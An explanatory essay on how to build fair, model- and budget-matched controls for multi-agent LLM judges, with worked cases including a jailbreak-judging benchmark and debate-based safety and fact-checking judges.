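# Matched small-model prompt baselines as controls for multi-agent LLM judges

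## Prompted judges, debate judges and what each one costs

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or labels the output of another system. Developers use LLM judges in benchmarks, safety tests and training when there are too many answers for people to read. In training, a judge's preference can act as the reward signal. Most LLM judges are one model with one set of instructions. Some researchers instead build a judge from several agents, which are instances of a model that read and answer one another's arguments before the judge gives a verdict. Some of these designs have scored higher than a single prompted model, but the single model often had simpler instructions and far less computation, so the scores don't yet show that the arguing helped. Testing that requires a matched baseline, which is a prompted judge that runs on the same model with equally good instructions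 and the same amount of computation.

### What a judge does

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of the judge's task. A user asked for the most effective ways to deal with stress. One chatbot replied with seven short tips (exercise, sleep, time management and so on), and another with eight, explained slightly more fully. The judge receives the question, both replies and a rubric listing the criteria, which here are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The judge gives each reply an overall score from 1 to 10 and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The human annotators called this pair a tie, so a tie counts as the right answer.

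The judges in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) marked a student's answer correct or incorrect against a reference solution. In a second set of tasks, they rated summaries and conversations from 1 to 5.

Laddha and colleagues list drawbacks of the common practice of using large proprietary models as judges. The fees become large when there are tens of thousands of items. The text under review leaves the local network, which may be unacceptable if it is private. The provider can also change the model without notice while keeping its name, so earlier scores can no longer be reproduced, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which studies debate in question answering rather than in judging, gives experimenters two more reasons to use small models. They are cheap enough for many control runs (the study has more than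 5,500 debate and control runs), and they still fail on standard tasks, which leaves a debate something to improve.

Researchers don't agree on how large a "small" model can be. Laddha and colleagues set the limit at 14 billion parameters, the trained numbers inside a model, which is sensible for judges. The pool that Ferreira and colleagues used runs to 32 billion and includes a few larger models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The best judge in the *SLMJury* tests, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with an automatic answer checker on 89.55% of 64,824 judgments, but it was given the reference answer, which makes the task much easier than comparing two lists of stress tips. A model can also be too small to judge well. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of responses to a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.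 On hard chat comparisons and on safety comparisons, it chose the better response less often than chance, both with a plain prompt and when it reasoned first.

### From one prompt to a debate

A prompt-only judge is an off-the-shelf model given instructions, with no extra training and no exchange between agents. The simplest one in *SLMJury* uses a prompt of a few lines that contains the question, the correct answer and the student's answer, with an instruction to reply with exactly one word. Laddha and colleagues cap this reply at ten tokens (words or pieces of words). In their longer version, the model explains its reasoning before giving the verdict, with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Each version needs one call to the model, meaning one request and one reply.

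A debate judge has two or more agents that read and answer one another before the verdict. *ChatEval* was an early use of debate for evaluation. All its agents run on the same model, either GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 (both since superseded). They share a prompt template that contains the question, the two replies, the criteria, and a notice that other referees are working on the same task. The template also has slots for the discussion so far and for a role. The roles are short personas such as Critic, Psychologist, Scientist or General Public. The Critic, for example, is told to look at fluency and wording and to question the other referees' judgments.

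In the standard form of debate, which Chan and colleagues call one-by-one, the first agent writes an opinion. The program copies it into the second agent's discussion slot, the second agent writes, and so on until every agent has had a turn, which completes one round. In the next round, the agents write again with the earlier messages in view. They don't have to reach agreement. After the last round, the program extracts a verdict from each agent and takes the majority, or the average if the verdicts are scores.

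For the stress item, Chan and colleagues print a discussion among three agents named Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice's first message rates the second reply higher for its extra detail. Bob's does too, but adds that the first reply is more concise. Carol's rates the two as equally valuable. Later, Alice's still leans towards the second reply, while the other messages shift towards "it depends on the reader". The final verdict is a tie, which matches the human annotators' verdict. However, this is a single item, and a lone judge might also have reached a tie on it at the first attempt.

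Chan and colleagues also tried two other ways of passing messages. In one, all agents write at the same time and see each other's messages only in the next round. In the other, an extra model summarises each round and the agents read the summary. With three GPT-3.5 agents over two rounds, one-by-one debate reached 60% accuracy and the two alternatives 55% each, against 53.8% for a single agent. Changing how messages were passed therefore shifted accuracy by 5 points, nearly as much as the 6.2-point advantage of one-by-one debate over a single agent.

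### Calls and tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) notes in *PACE* that K agents over T rounds make roughly K × T calls, where a single agent makes one. The default *ChatEval* set-up, with two agents and two rounds, makes four. Three agents over two rounds make six, and adding a summariser after each round brings that to eight. Ferreira and colleagues ran three agents over three rounds, which makes nine. Laddha and colleagues tested a debate in which three agents first give independent verdicts and stop if they are unanimous. Otherwise they continue for up to five more rounds, so an item takes between three and eighteen calls.

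The number of calls is a crude measure because calls differ in length. Input tokens make up the prompt, which contains the instructions, the item and, in a debate, whatever the other agents have written. Generated tokens make up the model's output, including any reasoning before the verdict. Total tokens are the sum of both across all calls. Each call sends the whole prompt, so the input is counted again every time.

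Suppose that the prompt with its item is 1,000 tokens long, that every reply takes 200, and that from the second round on each agent reads the other agents' messages from the round before. The costs per item are then:

| Judge | Calls | Generated tokens | Input tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 8,400 |
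| Debate, 3 agents, 3 rounds | 9 | 1,800 | 11,400 | 13,200 |
| Nine separate prompts | 9 | 1,800 | 9,000 | 10,800 |

The last two rows have the same number of calls and generated tokens, but the debate uses more tokens in total because its agents read each other's messages. The gap widens when the item is short and the messages are long. In Ferreira and colleagues' runs, a debate with three agents over three rounds had nearly the same budget as nine independent answers when measured by generated tokens (1.06 times as many), but it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

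Prices depend on it too. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of judging N items as

C = N · (α·B_in + β·B),

where B_in is the length of the prompt, B the number of tokens the judge may generate, and α and β the prices of an input and a generated token. From this they estimate that a ten-token verdict is nearly 800 times cheaper than a reasoned one. That holds only if the prompt costs next to nothing. With a prompt of 500 tokens and input at a quarter of the output price, the ratio falls to about 60, and it falls further if the reasoned verdict stops well short of its 8,192-token cap. A very terse judge spends most of its money on reading.

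### Accuracy and Cohen's κ

Researchers decide which of two judges is better by comparing both with reference labels, usually human ones. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge and the reference agree. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when most items have the same label. If people rate 80 of 100 summaries as good, a judge that calls every summary good has an accuracy of 80%, even though it never distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

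Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The observed agreement p_o is the same as accuracy. The expected agreement p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates of "good" and "poor". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

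For the judge that always answers "good", p_e is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80. Since p_o is also 0.80, κ is 0. A second judge that agrees with the people on 66 of the good summaries and 14 of the poor ones also has an accuracy of 80%. It called 72 summaries good (the 66, plus 6 that people thought poor) and 28 poor, so p_e = 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.632, and κ = (0.80 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) ≈ 0.46.

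Real judges differ in this way. Laddha and colleagues compared small models with human ratings of 1,600 summaries, counting a score of 4 or 5 as good. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had similar accuracy, at 69.03% and 68.67%, but their κ values were 0.065 and 0.350. Comparing a debate judge with its baseline on accuracy alone can therefore miss a large difference, or suggest one that comes only from choosing the more common label more often.

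### What changes when a debate replaces a prompt

With GPT-3.5, the default *ChatEval* debate raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0% and κ from 0.27 to 0.33. With GPT-4, the gains were smaller: accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.8% and κ from 0.36 to 0.40. The test had only 80 questions, so the accuracy gains amount to five more correct verdicts with GPT-3.5 and two more with GPT-4. If the gains are real despite the small sample, the remaining question is what produced them.

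The single judge used the same template as the debaters, without the persona or the discussion. The debaters also made four calls instead of one and combined more than one verdict at the end. Any of these four differences could raise a score by itself, and a single before-and-after figure does not separate their effects.

Chan and colleagues ran one test that helps a little to separate the effect of the roles from that of the discussion. They gave both agents the same neutral role and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell back to 53.8%, the same as the single judge's, with κ at 0.25. They conclude that diverse roles are essential to the debate. That may be so, but the result fits at least as well with the roles producing the gain and the discussion adding nothing. They report no run in which agents have different roles but never see each other's messages, which would decide between the two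 explanations. The models also ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt gives nearly the same reply each time, so two agents with the same role had little to disagree about.

Later systems change even more things at once. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, for instance, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) screen out refusals, select safety criteria and clean up the response before their agents start debating.

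Instructions and extra computation can shift a judge's score without any debate. Jayarao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge on its own. A written rubric raised its score on safety comparisons from 84.19% to 95.34%. Letting it reason before the verdict raised its average over four categories by about 10.5 points and took 1.82 times the computation. Both gains are larger than any that debate achieved in *ChatEval*, though the models and data were different. The gain also depends on how the extra computation is used. Taking the best of three attempts tripled the computation but added less than 2 points in every category.

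Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts the uses of extra computation into more samples, more thinking and more agents, and argues that their effects cannot be separated by comparing a system with one quick pass. He audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. The advantage disappeared against the several-answer baseline in 53 of those comparisons.

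A fair control therefore has to match the debate judge in more than one way. A control is model-matched if it runs on exactly the same model, and budget-matched if it may use as many tokens. The experimenter has to specify which kind of token is counted. The single judge in *ChatEval* is model-matched but far from budget-matched.

The simplest control that can meet both conditions is sample-and-vote, also called self-consistency. It samples several independent verdicts on an item from the same model and takes the majority, or the average if the verdicts are scores.

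Ferreira and colleagues ran the question-answering version of this control across 23 models and four automatically scored tasks. A single agent averaged 80.4%, three agents debating over three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a majority vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. The vote generated about as many tokens as the debate but used less than a third as many in total. Without the vote for comparison, an author could easily have credited the four-point gain to the debate.

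## Choosing the controls, with a jailbreak judge as the worked case

The right controls depend on why you are comparing judges. A company deciding which judge to buy to check a million chatbot replies can compare complete systems, whatever model and prompts each one uses, because it will pay for the complete system. A researcher who wants to know whether debate helps needs matched controls. It is easy to mistake the company's kind of comparison for evidence about whether debate helps.

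*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, compares jailbreak judges. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful help from a chatbot that would normally refuse, and a jailbreak judge decides whether the chatbot gave that help. A multi-agent judge agreed best with people, with an F1 score of 0.99. F1 is high only when a judge catches most of the harmful replies and raises few false alarms. LlamaGuard, a single model trained specially to classify unsafe text, scored 0.90, but it ran 47 times faster and used about an eighteenth of the tokens. A buyer can use these figures to choose between the two judges. They are little use to a researcher trying to explain the gap of 0.09, because the judges differ in training, instructions and amount of computation, and any of these could account for it.

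### A ladder of controls

To isolate the effect of debate, a researcher runs several controls on the same model that the debate judge uses. The first few controls include progressively more of the debate judge's components, so comparing their results shows what each component adds.

| Control | What it shares with the debate judge | What else could explain a win for the debate judge |
|---|---|---|
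| Simple prompt | Model | Instructions, preparation of the text, extra tokens |
| Prompt with the full rubric | Model, instructions | Preparation of the text, extra tokens |
| Zero-round variant | Model, instructions, preparation | Extra tokens |
| Sample-and-vote at equal budget | Model, instructions, preparation, tokens | A chance to reconsider |
| Self-revision at equal budget | Model, instructions, preparation, tokens, a chance to reconsider | Little besides the other agents' messages |
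| Another multi-agent design | Model, approximate cost | Any difference between the two designs |

The first control is a simple prompt containing the item and a request for a score. The second gives a single judge the same criteria, scale and definitions that the debaters have. If a debate judge beats the simple prompt, almost anything could be the cause, but the simple prompt is still worth running because the difference in performance between the two controls shows how much the instructions matter.

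Some debate judges also filter or clean the text before the agents start. An ordinary prompt lacks this step, but the zero-round variant keeps it because it is the whole judging pipeline with the debate switched off. The difference in performance between the zero-round variant and the full system is the effect of adding the debate stage. However, that stage adds both an exchange of arguments and many extra tokens, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

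Two more controls separate the effect of the exchange between judges from the effect of the extra tokens. One of them, sample-and-vote, uses the debate's token budget for independent verdicts, ideally from the zero-round variant so that the preparation stays the same. There is a reasonable argument that debate should do better. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that a majority vote can fail even when individual agents have the right answer. Suppose that two of five judges notice that a chatbot's dangerous-looking instructions leave out the crucial step, and the other three don't. The two are outvoted, and the others never see what they noticed. In a debate, the other three could read it and change their verdicts. But they could also talk the two out of a correct verdict, so the researcher has to run the vote to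 find out whether debate does better.

In the self-revision control, one agent rereads its own verdict and revises it over several rounds. This keeps the debate's step-by-step form and its budget but removes the other agents. If a debate judge beats the vote but only matches self-revision, its gain over the vote came from revision and didn't require a second agent.

Another multi-agent design can serve as a comparison, but it is not part of the ladder. A common choice in jailbreak research is JailJudge. *JAILJUDGE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a benchmark. Several judging agents assess the reply, then a voting stage and an inference stage combine their assessments into one decision. If a debate judge beats JailJudge on the same model at the same cost, it is the better design of the two. But the designs differ in their prompts, their stages and how they combine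 verdicts, so a researcher can't credit the win to debate.

The equal-budget controls matter mainly when the debate judge beats a single prompt. If it loses, the researcher already knows that the extra tokens and the exchange together failed to help.

### What the intermediate controls reveal

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a debate judge that lost, and their controls show why. They compared judges' scores with human scores on 600 Korean essays, rated on three criteria, and 700 machine-written summaries, rated on four. All scores ran from 1 to 5. They ran the experiment on each of six models, five of them open-weight with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge first score the text separately. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revise their own over four more rounds. The final score is the average of the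 two.

Besides a single neutral judge, the researchers ran the strict judge alone, a debate between two neutral judges, and a strict-lenient debate in which the agents saw each other's reasons but not scores. The table gives averages over the six models. RMSE (root mean square error) measures the typical distance from the human score in points, with extra weight on large errors, so lower is better.

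| Judge | Essays: RMSE | Essays: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 3.49 | – | 4.29 |
| Single neutral judge | 0.644 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 3.67 |
| Debate, two neutral judges | 0.733 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 3.96 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 3.83 |
| Same, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 3.67 |

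The results suggest that the strict and lenient roles, more than discussion itself, make the judges worse. Comparing only the single judge with the strict-lenient debate would make discussion look like the cause. But two neutral judges who debate do only slightly worse than one on essays and about as well on summaries, and the strict prompt alone makes judging worse than any amount of neutral discussion does. Hiding the scores made the errors larger, which is evidence against the agents just anchoring on each other's scores.

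The exchange also had some effect, though. Song and colleagues ran the lenient judge alone as well, and the debate's final score was well below the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' separate scores. Averaging those scores without any discussion would have given a higher result, so the discussion must have pulled the pair towards the strict side. *ChatEval* didn't compare the same roles with and without the exchange. Any debate judge whose agents play roles needs this comparison, which in practice means giving the agents in the vote the same role prompts as the debaters.

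The intermediate controls can also shrink a debate judge's apparent success. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, built a safety judge in which an attacker agent argues that a chatbot's reply is dangerous and a defender agent argues that it isn't. Both must base their arguments on passages that a search step retrieves from written policies, such as a company's usage rules. The researchers compared it with other judges on two models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, both above the usual limit for a small model. These are the average F1 scores over eight sets of safety data:

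| Judge | Llama-3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning prompt | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Vote among several agents | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| JailJudge | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CourtGuard, one round | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On the Llama model, the debate scores 0.41 higher than the ordinary prompt but ties with a single prompt that makes the model reason first. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that their citation-based debate gives a better safety signal than a single pass. The Llama results don't support that conclusion when the single pass uses the reasoning prompt. The GPT-OSS results give it some support, since the debate leads the reasoning prompt by 0.04 and the vote by 0.03. But only the debaters had the retrieved policies, which may explain the lead just as well as the arguing does. A zero-round variant, in which one judge reads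 the same passages and decides, would help show which is responsible.

### A benchmark of jailbreak attempts

The study by Lin and colleagues is a useful worked case because it covers several of these controls on small models and gives a price for each. Its abstract reports an improvement over "matched small-model prompt baselines".

Lin and colleagues first built a benchmark, HAJailBench, from 100 harmful goals in a public collection. They collected 11,100 replies from eleven chatbot configurations, using twelve kinds of prompt ranging from the plain request to elaborate multi-turn jailbreaks. People scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it would help someone do harm. A score of 1 or 2 means the reply is irrelevant or gives away almost nothing, and a 9 or 10 means it gives direct, detailed and usable help. The researchers treat 1 to 4 as safe, 5 and 6 as suspicious, and 7 to 10 as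 unsafe.

The plain requests got harmful help about 5% of the time, and the most effective kind of jailbreak got it about 59% of the time. Because so few replies to the plain requests were harmful, accuracy would be misleading there, so the study reports Cohen's κ instead.

To label the replies, one person first scored each one. If that score and the scores of two model judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, spanned more than two points, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores. This is a sensible way to save work, but it probably favours GPT-4o a little when GPT-4o is itself under test, because nobody rechecked a reply if the first annotator and both models made the same mistake.

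### The debate judge and its baselines

The debate judge has four stages. In the first, a helper model gives clear refusals a safe score. For the remaining replies, the second stage removes garbled strings and formatting debris, then selects five relevant safety aspects from a list of eleven that includes privacy violations, misinformation and illegal activities. Lin and colleagues added this selection because small models tend to forget the topic in long conversations, and a fixed set of aspects keeps the agents on the same subject.

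The debate is the third stage. A critic agent argues that the reply is unsafe and proposes a risk level. A defender agent challenges this with other readings of the text or evidence the critic missed, and proposes its own level. They continue for a set number of rounds, but stop early if they agree on a level or start repeating themselves. In the last stage, a judge agent reads the whole exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the program converts into the label.

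Lin and colleagues compared this system with three others on the same backbones, Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Pair Judge, the simple prompt, reads the request and the reply and returns a score in one pass. Align Judge also takes one pass, but its prompt contains a structured safety rubric in the style of the debate system's final judge, so it fits the second place on the ladder fairly well. The third system is JailJudge. For reference, they also included GPT-4o, which judged in one pass with the same rubric, and several models with special safety training.

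They also ran the debate system with different numbers of rounds, including none. One zero-round variant keeps the preparation, and another, the stripped variant, reduces it. The table shows results for the largest backbone, Qwen3-14B. Costs are in ten-thousandths of a dollar per reply, at July and August 2025 prices. The two prompt baselines come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Judge | κ | Cost |
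|---|---|---|
| Pair Judge (earlier version) | 0.1239 | 0.45 |
| Align Judge (earlier version) | 0.5267 | 0.56 |
| Debate system, zero rounds, stripped | 0.5200 | 0.60 |
| Debate system, zero rounds | 0.5709 | 1.24 |
| Debate system, one round | 0.6955 | 2.87 |
| Debate system, three rounds | 0.7331 | 4.13 |
| Debate system, five rounds | 0.7221 | 4.66 |
| JailJudge | 0.5545 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0.7589 | 9.03 |

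It looks safe to combine figures from the two versions of the paper, though this is normally risky. The earlier version counts 12,000 replies instead of 11,100, and where both versions list the same judge, the later cost is about 8% higher, which matches the ratio of 12,000 to 11,100. The κ values for zero, one and five rounds are the same to four decimal places. Most of the figures therefore seem to come from the same runs, with the total cost divided by a corrected number of replies. With that correction, Align Judge costs 0.60, the same as the variant stripped of preparation and debate, and the two have nearly the same κ, so without those parts the system performs like one good prompt.

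### Where the gain comes from

κ rises by 0.61 from Pair Judge to the three-round debate. About 0.40 of that comes from replacing the short prompt with the rubric, which costs an extra thousandth of a cent per reply. The preparation adds another 0.04 or 0.05, and the debate stage adds 0.16. If Lin and colleagues had used the short prompt as their only baseline, which many people would accept as reasonable, the debate would have looked nearly four times as effective as it does against the zero-round variant.

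An improvement of 0.16 is still large, and it is the study's best evidence that the debate stage helps. Everything before the debate is the same in both variants. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agents refining their views in response to each other. That is possible, but the results for the separate rounds fit it rather loosely. The first round accounts for 0.125 of the 0.162, and the next two together add 0.038. By the end of the first round, the defender may have answered the critic once, but the critic has had no chance to reply. Most of the benefit might come from giving the final judge a case for each side, which a critic and a defender could supply without seeing each other's text.

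κ falls slightly after three rounds, but the 0.011 difference between three and five rounds is small enough to be noise. Lin and colleagues also chose three rounds as the best setting using the same replies they report results on, which inflates the result somewhat. Neither point changes the overall finding, because κ is already much higher with one round than with none.

The value of the preparation also seems to depend on whether there is a debate. In the earlier version, the three-round debate scored 0.7352 with aspects from the fixed list, 0.7300 when the model made up its own aspects and 0.7239 with no aspects. The fixed list beat self-chosen aspects by only 0.005, though Lin and colleagues call its advantage considerable. Without a debate, the preparation as a whole raised the score by 0.05. The two figures don't cover exactly the same steps, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests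 that the debate and the preparation provide some of the same benefit. If so, the measured gain from each depends on which one the researcher adds first.

Lin and colleagues drew up the eleven aspects from the same 100 goals that the benchmark uses, which gives the debate judge some advance information about the test goals. But the judge does almost as well without any aspects, so this can't explain much of its lead.

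The larger problem is that the budgets don't match. The prompt baselines use the same model as the debate judge, and Align Judge has comparable instructions, but the three-round debate costs 3.3 times as much as the zero-round variant and 6.9 times as much as the stripped one. For the price of one debate, Lin and colleagues could have taken a majority vote over about seven single-pass verdicts on each reply. They report no such vote.

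It is hard to guess how much of the 0.16 gap a vote would close. Voting over repeated samples removes errors that a model makes at random but keeps the ones it makes every time. Jayarao and colleagues gained little from taking the best of three attempts, which suggests that a vote would leave most of the gap. But in the *CourtGuard* tests, the vote equalled the debate on one model and came close on the other. The debate judge may well beat a vote on HAJailBench, but the existing runs don't show whether it would.

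### Does JailJudge settle the question of budget?

Lin and colleagues have a good reply available. JailJudge also makes many calls, runs on the same models and costs about the same, yet it scores lower. If extra computation were the whole explanation, JailJudge should have benefited too. The pattern holds on all four backbones:

| Backbone | JailJudge: κ | JailJudge: cost | Debate judge: κ | Debate judge: cost |
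|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4334 | 2.51 | 0.5233 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5121 | 2.71 | 0.6440 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5626 | 4.58 | 0.6532 | 4.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5545 | 4.30 | 0.7331 | 4.13 |

The debate judge scores 0.09 to 0.18 higher each time and never costs more. This rules out the explanation that any system that spends this much will score this well. Lin and colleagues say they included JailJudge to test whether the gains come from the framework's design rather than the choice of model, and the comparison also answers that question.

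But a budget-matched test needs the best use of the money without debate, or at least a good one, and JailJudge is a poor one here. On Qwen3-14B it scores 0.5545, only about 0.03 above Align Judge at roughly seven times the price. The zero-round variant scores 0.5709 and costs less than a third as much as JailJudge. Since a control can leave most of its 4.13 budget unspent, the zero-round variant also fits the budget and is the stronger control. On this backbone, then, the comparison with JailJudge adds nothing to the case for debate beyond what the zero-round comparison already showed.

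JailJudge has also shown weakness outside HAJailBench. In the *CourtGuard* tests on Llama-3-70B, it scored 0.78 while a single reasoning prompt scored 0.84, though on GPT-OSS-20B it did as well as the vote. Lin and colleagues note that systems like JailJudge usually depend on strong base models. A new system designed for small models is therefore likely to beat it, and doing so doesn't show that the new system is better than other ways of using the same tokens.

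### The same table for a buyer

A buyer choosing only between GPT-4o and the three-round debate on Qwen3-14B can ignore most of these difficulties. Judging all 11,100 replies costs about $4.60 with the debate and about $10 with GPT-4o, and the debate's κ is only 0.026 lower. The real difference in κ may be smaller, since the labelling procedure probably favours GPT-4o slightly. The debate judge is therefore a reasonable purchase for this buyer, regardless of why it works.

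The table also shows that a larger model with less debate can score higher at a lower cost, which a headline comparison with GPT-4o would hide. One round of debate on the 14-billion-parameter model costs 2.87 and reaches 0.6955, while the main debate system on the 8-billion-parameter model costs 4.05 and reaches 0.6532.

Such advice goes out of date quickly because it depends on prices and which models are available, and GPT-4o is no longer the obvious alternative. It also depends on the data. LlamaGuard, the fast classifier, has a κ of 0.80 in *SoK* but −0.006 on HAJailBench, which is no better than chance. The two studies used different replies and may have used different versions of the model, and Lin and colleagues had to convert its safe-or-unsafe output to their ten-point scale. A buyer would do well to label a few hundred of their own replies before trusting either figure.

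### The missing runs

A few more runs on Qwen3-14B would do much to answer the researcher's question. The first is a majority vote over seven Align Judge verdicts, which would cost about as much as the three-round debate. A stronger version would prepare each reply once and then sample only the final verdict repeatedly. Judging by the two zero-round variants, the preparation costs about 0.64 and each verdict about 0.60, so the debate's budget would cover five or six verdicts on each prepared reply.

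The self-revision run would use the same prepared reply. A single agent would write an assessment, then reread and revise it until it had used as much compute as the critic and the defender use together. The final judge would read those notes instead of a debate. In another run, the critic and the defender would each write without seeing the other's text. This would show whether the first round helps because the agents answer each other or because the judge reads both sides.

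At the listed prices, each of these runs would cost about $5 for the whole benchmark. If the vote on prepared replies reached a κ of about 0.73, the debate would have added nothing beyond what repeated judging can provide. If the vote and the self-revision run both stayed near 0.57, Lin and colleagues would have strong evidence that a small model judges jailbreaks better when it reads an opponent's argument.

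## Matching the model and the prompt

Every control on the ladder requires the lone judge to run on the same model as the debaters and to have instructions as good as theirs. Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound, because two models of the same size can judge very differently, and a prompt copied word for word from a debate can work poorly for a judge working alone.

### A debate judge with the wrong reference

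Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a debate judge that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three agents, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, read the same claim and evidence. A sceptic looks for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepts support by paraphrase or direct inference, and a domain expert checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and part of the claim. The agents give independent verdicts in the first round. In the second, each agent sees the first-round arguments and may change its verdict. A fixed rule then takes the majority verdict. If there is no majority, the panel rejects the claim if the sceptic does, and otherwise abstains, which counts as an error.

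Ji compared this panel with a single judge that used a different model, GPT-5 mini, on six datasets totaling 1,950 items. Half the items in each dataset are supported claims, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Task | GPT-5 mini alone | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims with subtle edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (+4.5 to +12.4) |
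| Composed | Four claims joined, all must hold | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.5) |
| RAGTruth | Invented content in answers based on retrieved text | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to +4.2) |
| HaluEval | Invented answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to +2.9) |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims with detailed evidence | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

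Ji does not attribute the panel's better results on the first two datasets, or its worse results on the last, to debate. The panel and the reference run on different models, so the differences are between two complete systems. Ji writes that measuring the effect of debate would require comparing the panel with a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge under identical prompts, settings and evidence. The study has no such run, and Ji calls this its largest limitation.

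In a second comparison, on three of the datasets, Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model as the lone reference judge. On VitaminC the reference's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 90.9%, and the panel went from leading by 8.5 points to trailing by 1.3. On WiCE the reference's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.4%. Both changes in accuracy are larger than any difference between the panel and GPT-5 mini.

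The deficit of 1.3 points doesn't match the table, though. The panel's VitaminC score in the table is 85.3%, which would put it 5.6 points behind the reasoning model. The published differences for the other two datasets don't match the table either, so they may come from other runs of the panel. Ji doesn't explain the discrepancies. The panel loses its lead on VitaminC by either calculation, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

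The small gain on Composed is also less meaningful than its interval suggests. The single judge recognised only 0.2% of the supported claims there and the panel 3.8%, so both rejected nearly every claim and scored close to chance.

### Did the debate change the verdicts?

Ji also looked at recall, the share of items in a class that the judge labels correctly. On VitaminC, recall for supported claims rose from 58.4% to 76.4%, while recall for unsupported claims barely changed. On RAGTruth, the panel was stricter than the reference, with recall 10.7 points higher for unsupported claims and 6.7 points lower for supported ones. On SciFact, recall fell for both classes. Ji takes these shifts as evidence that debate mostly changes how strictly the panel judges and adds little new insight.

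That may be right, but the recall figures have the same problem as the headline ones. They compare a GPT-5 mini judge with a GPT-5.5 Chat panel, and a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge might be just as lenient on VitaminC without any debate.

The evidence from inside the panel is better because the model stays the same. Ji measured how far each second-round argument departed in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median distance was close to zero (0.068). The agents also made many of the same mistakes. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across datasets, and when those two agree, the sceptic can't outvote them.

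One comparison within the panel suggests that exchange between the agents helps. On WiCE, the agents reached 83.6% when they could see the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when Ji hid it. Both versions use the same model, so this comes closer to testing debate than anything in the headline table. However, it covers only one dataset, and the history presumably includes each agent's own earlier argument, so some of the 4.8-point gain could come from self-revision.

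### What counts as the same model

Parameter count poorly predicts how well a model judges. In Lin and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the debate judge did better on Qwen3-4B than on the older Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly twice the size. The difference in κ was about three-quarters of the gain from the whole debate stage on Qwen3-14B. A control run on a different 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hide most of a real effect or produce a false one.

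The control needs to use the same checkpoint, meaning the same file of trained weights, as the multi-agent judge. Models with similar names and the same size can be different checkpoints, as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are. Experimenters can't inspect the weights of a model they reach through a provider's interface, so the best substitute is to record its full dated identifier and run both judges in the same period. If the debate ran in March and the control in June, an unannounced update could account for the difference in their results.

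Even with the same checkpoint, the debate and the control may run at different numerical precisions. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A 14-billion-parameter model needs about 28 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each and about 7 at 4 bits. The rounding changes the model's output somewhat, and how much depends on the model and the quantization method. A researcher who runs the debate on a rented server and the control on a laptop may unintentionally use a different precision for each.

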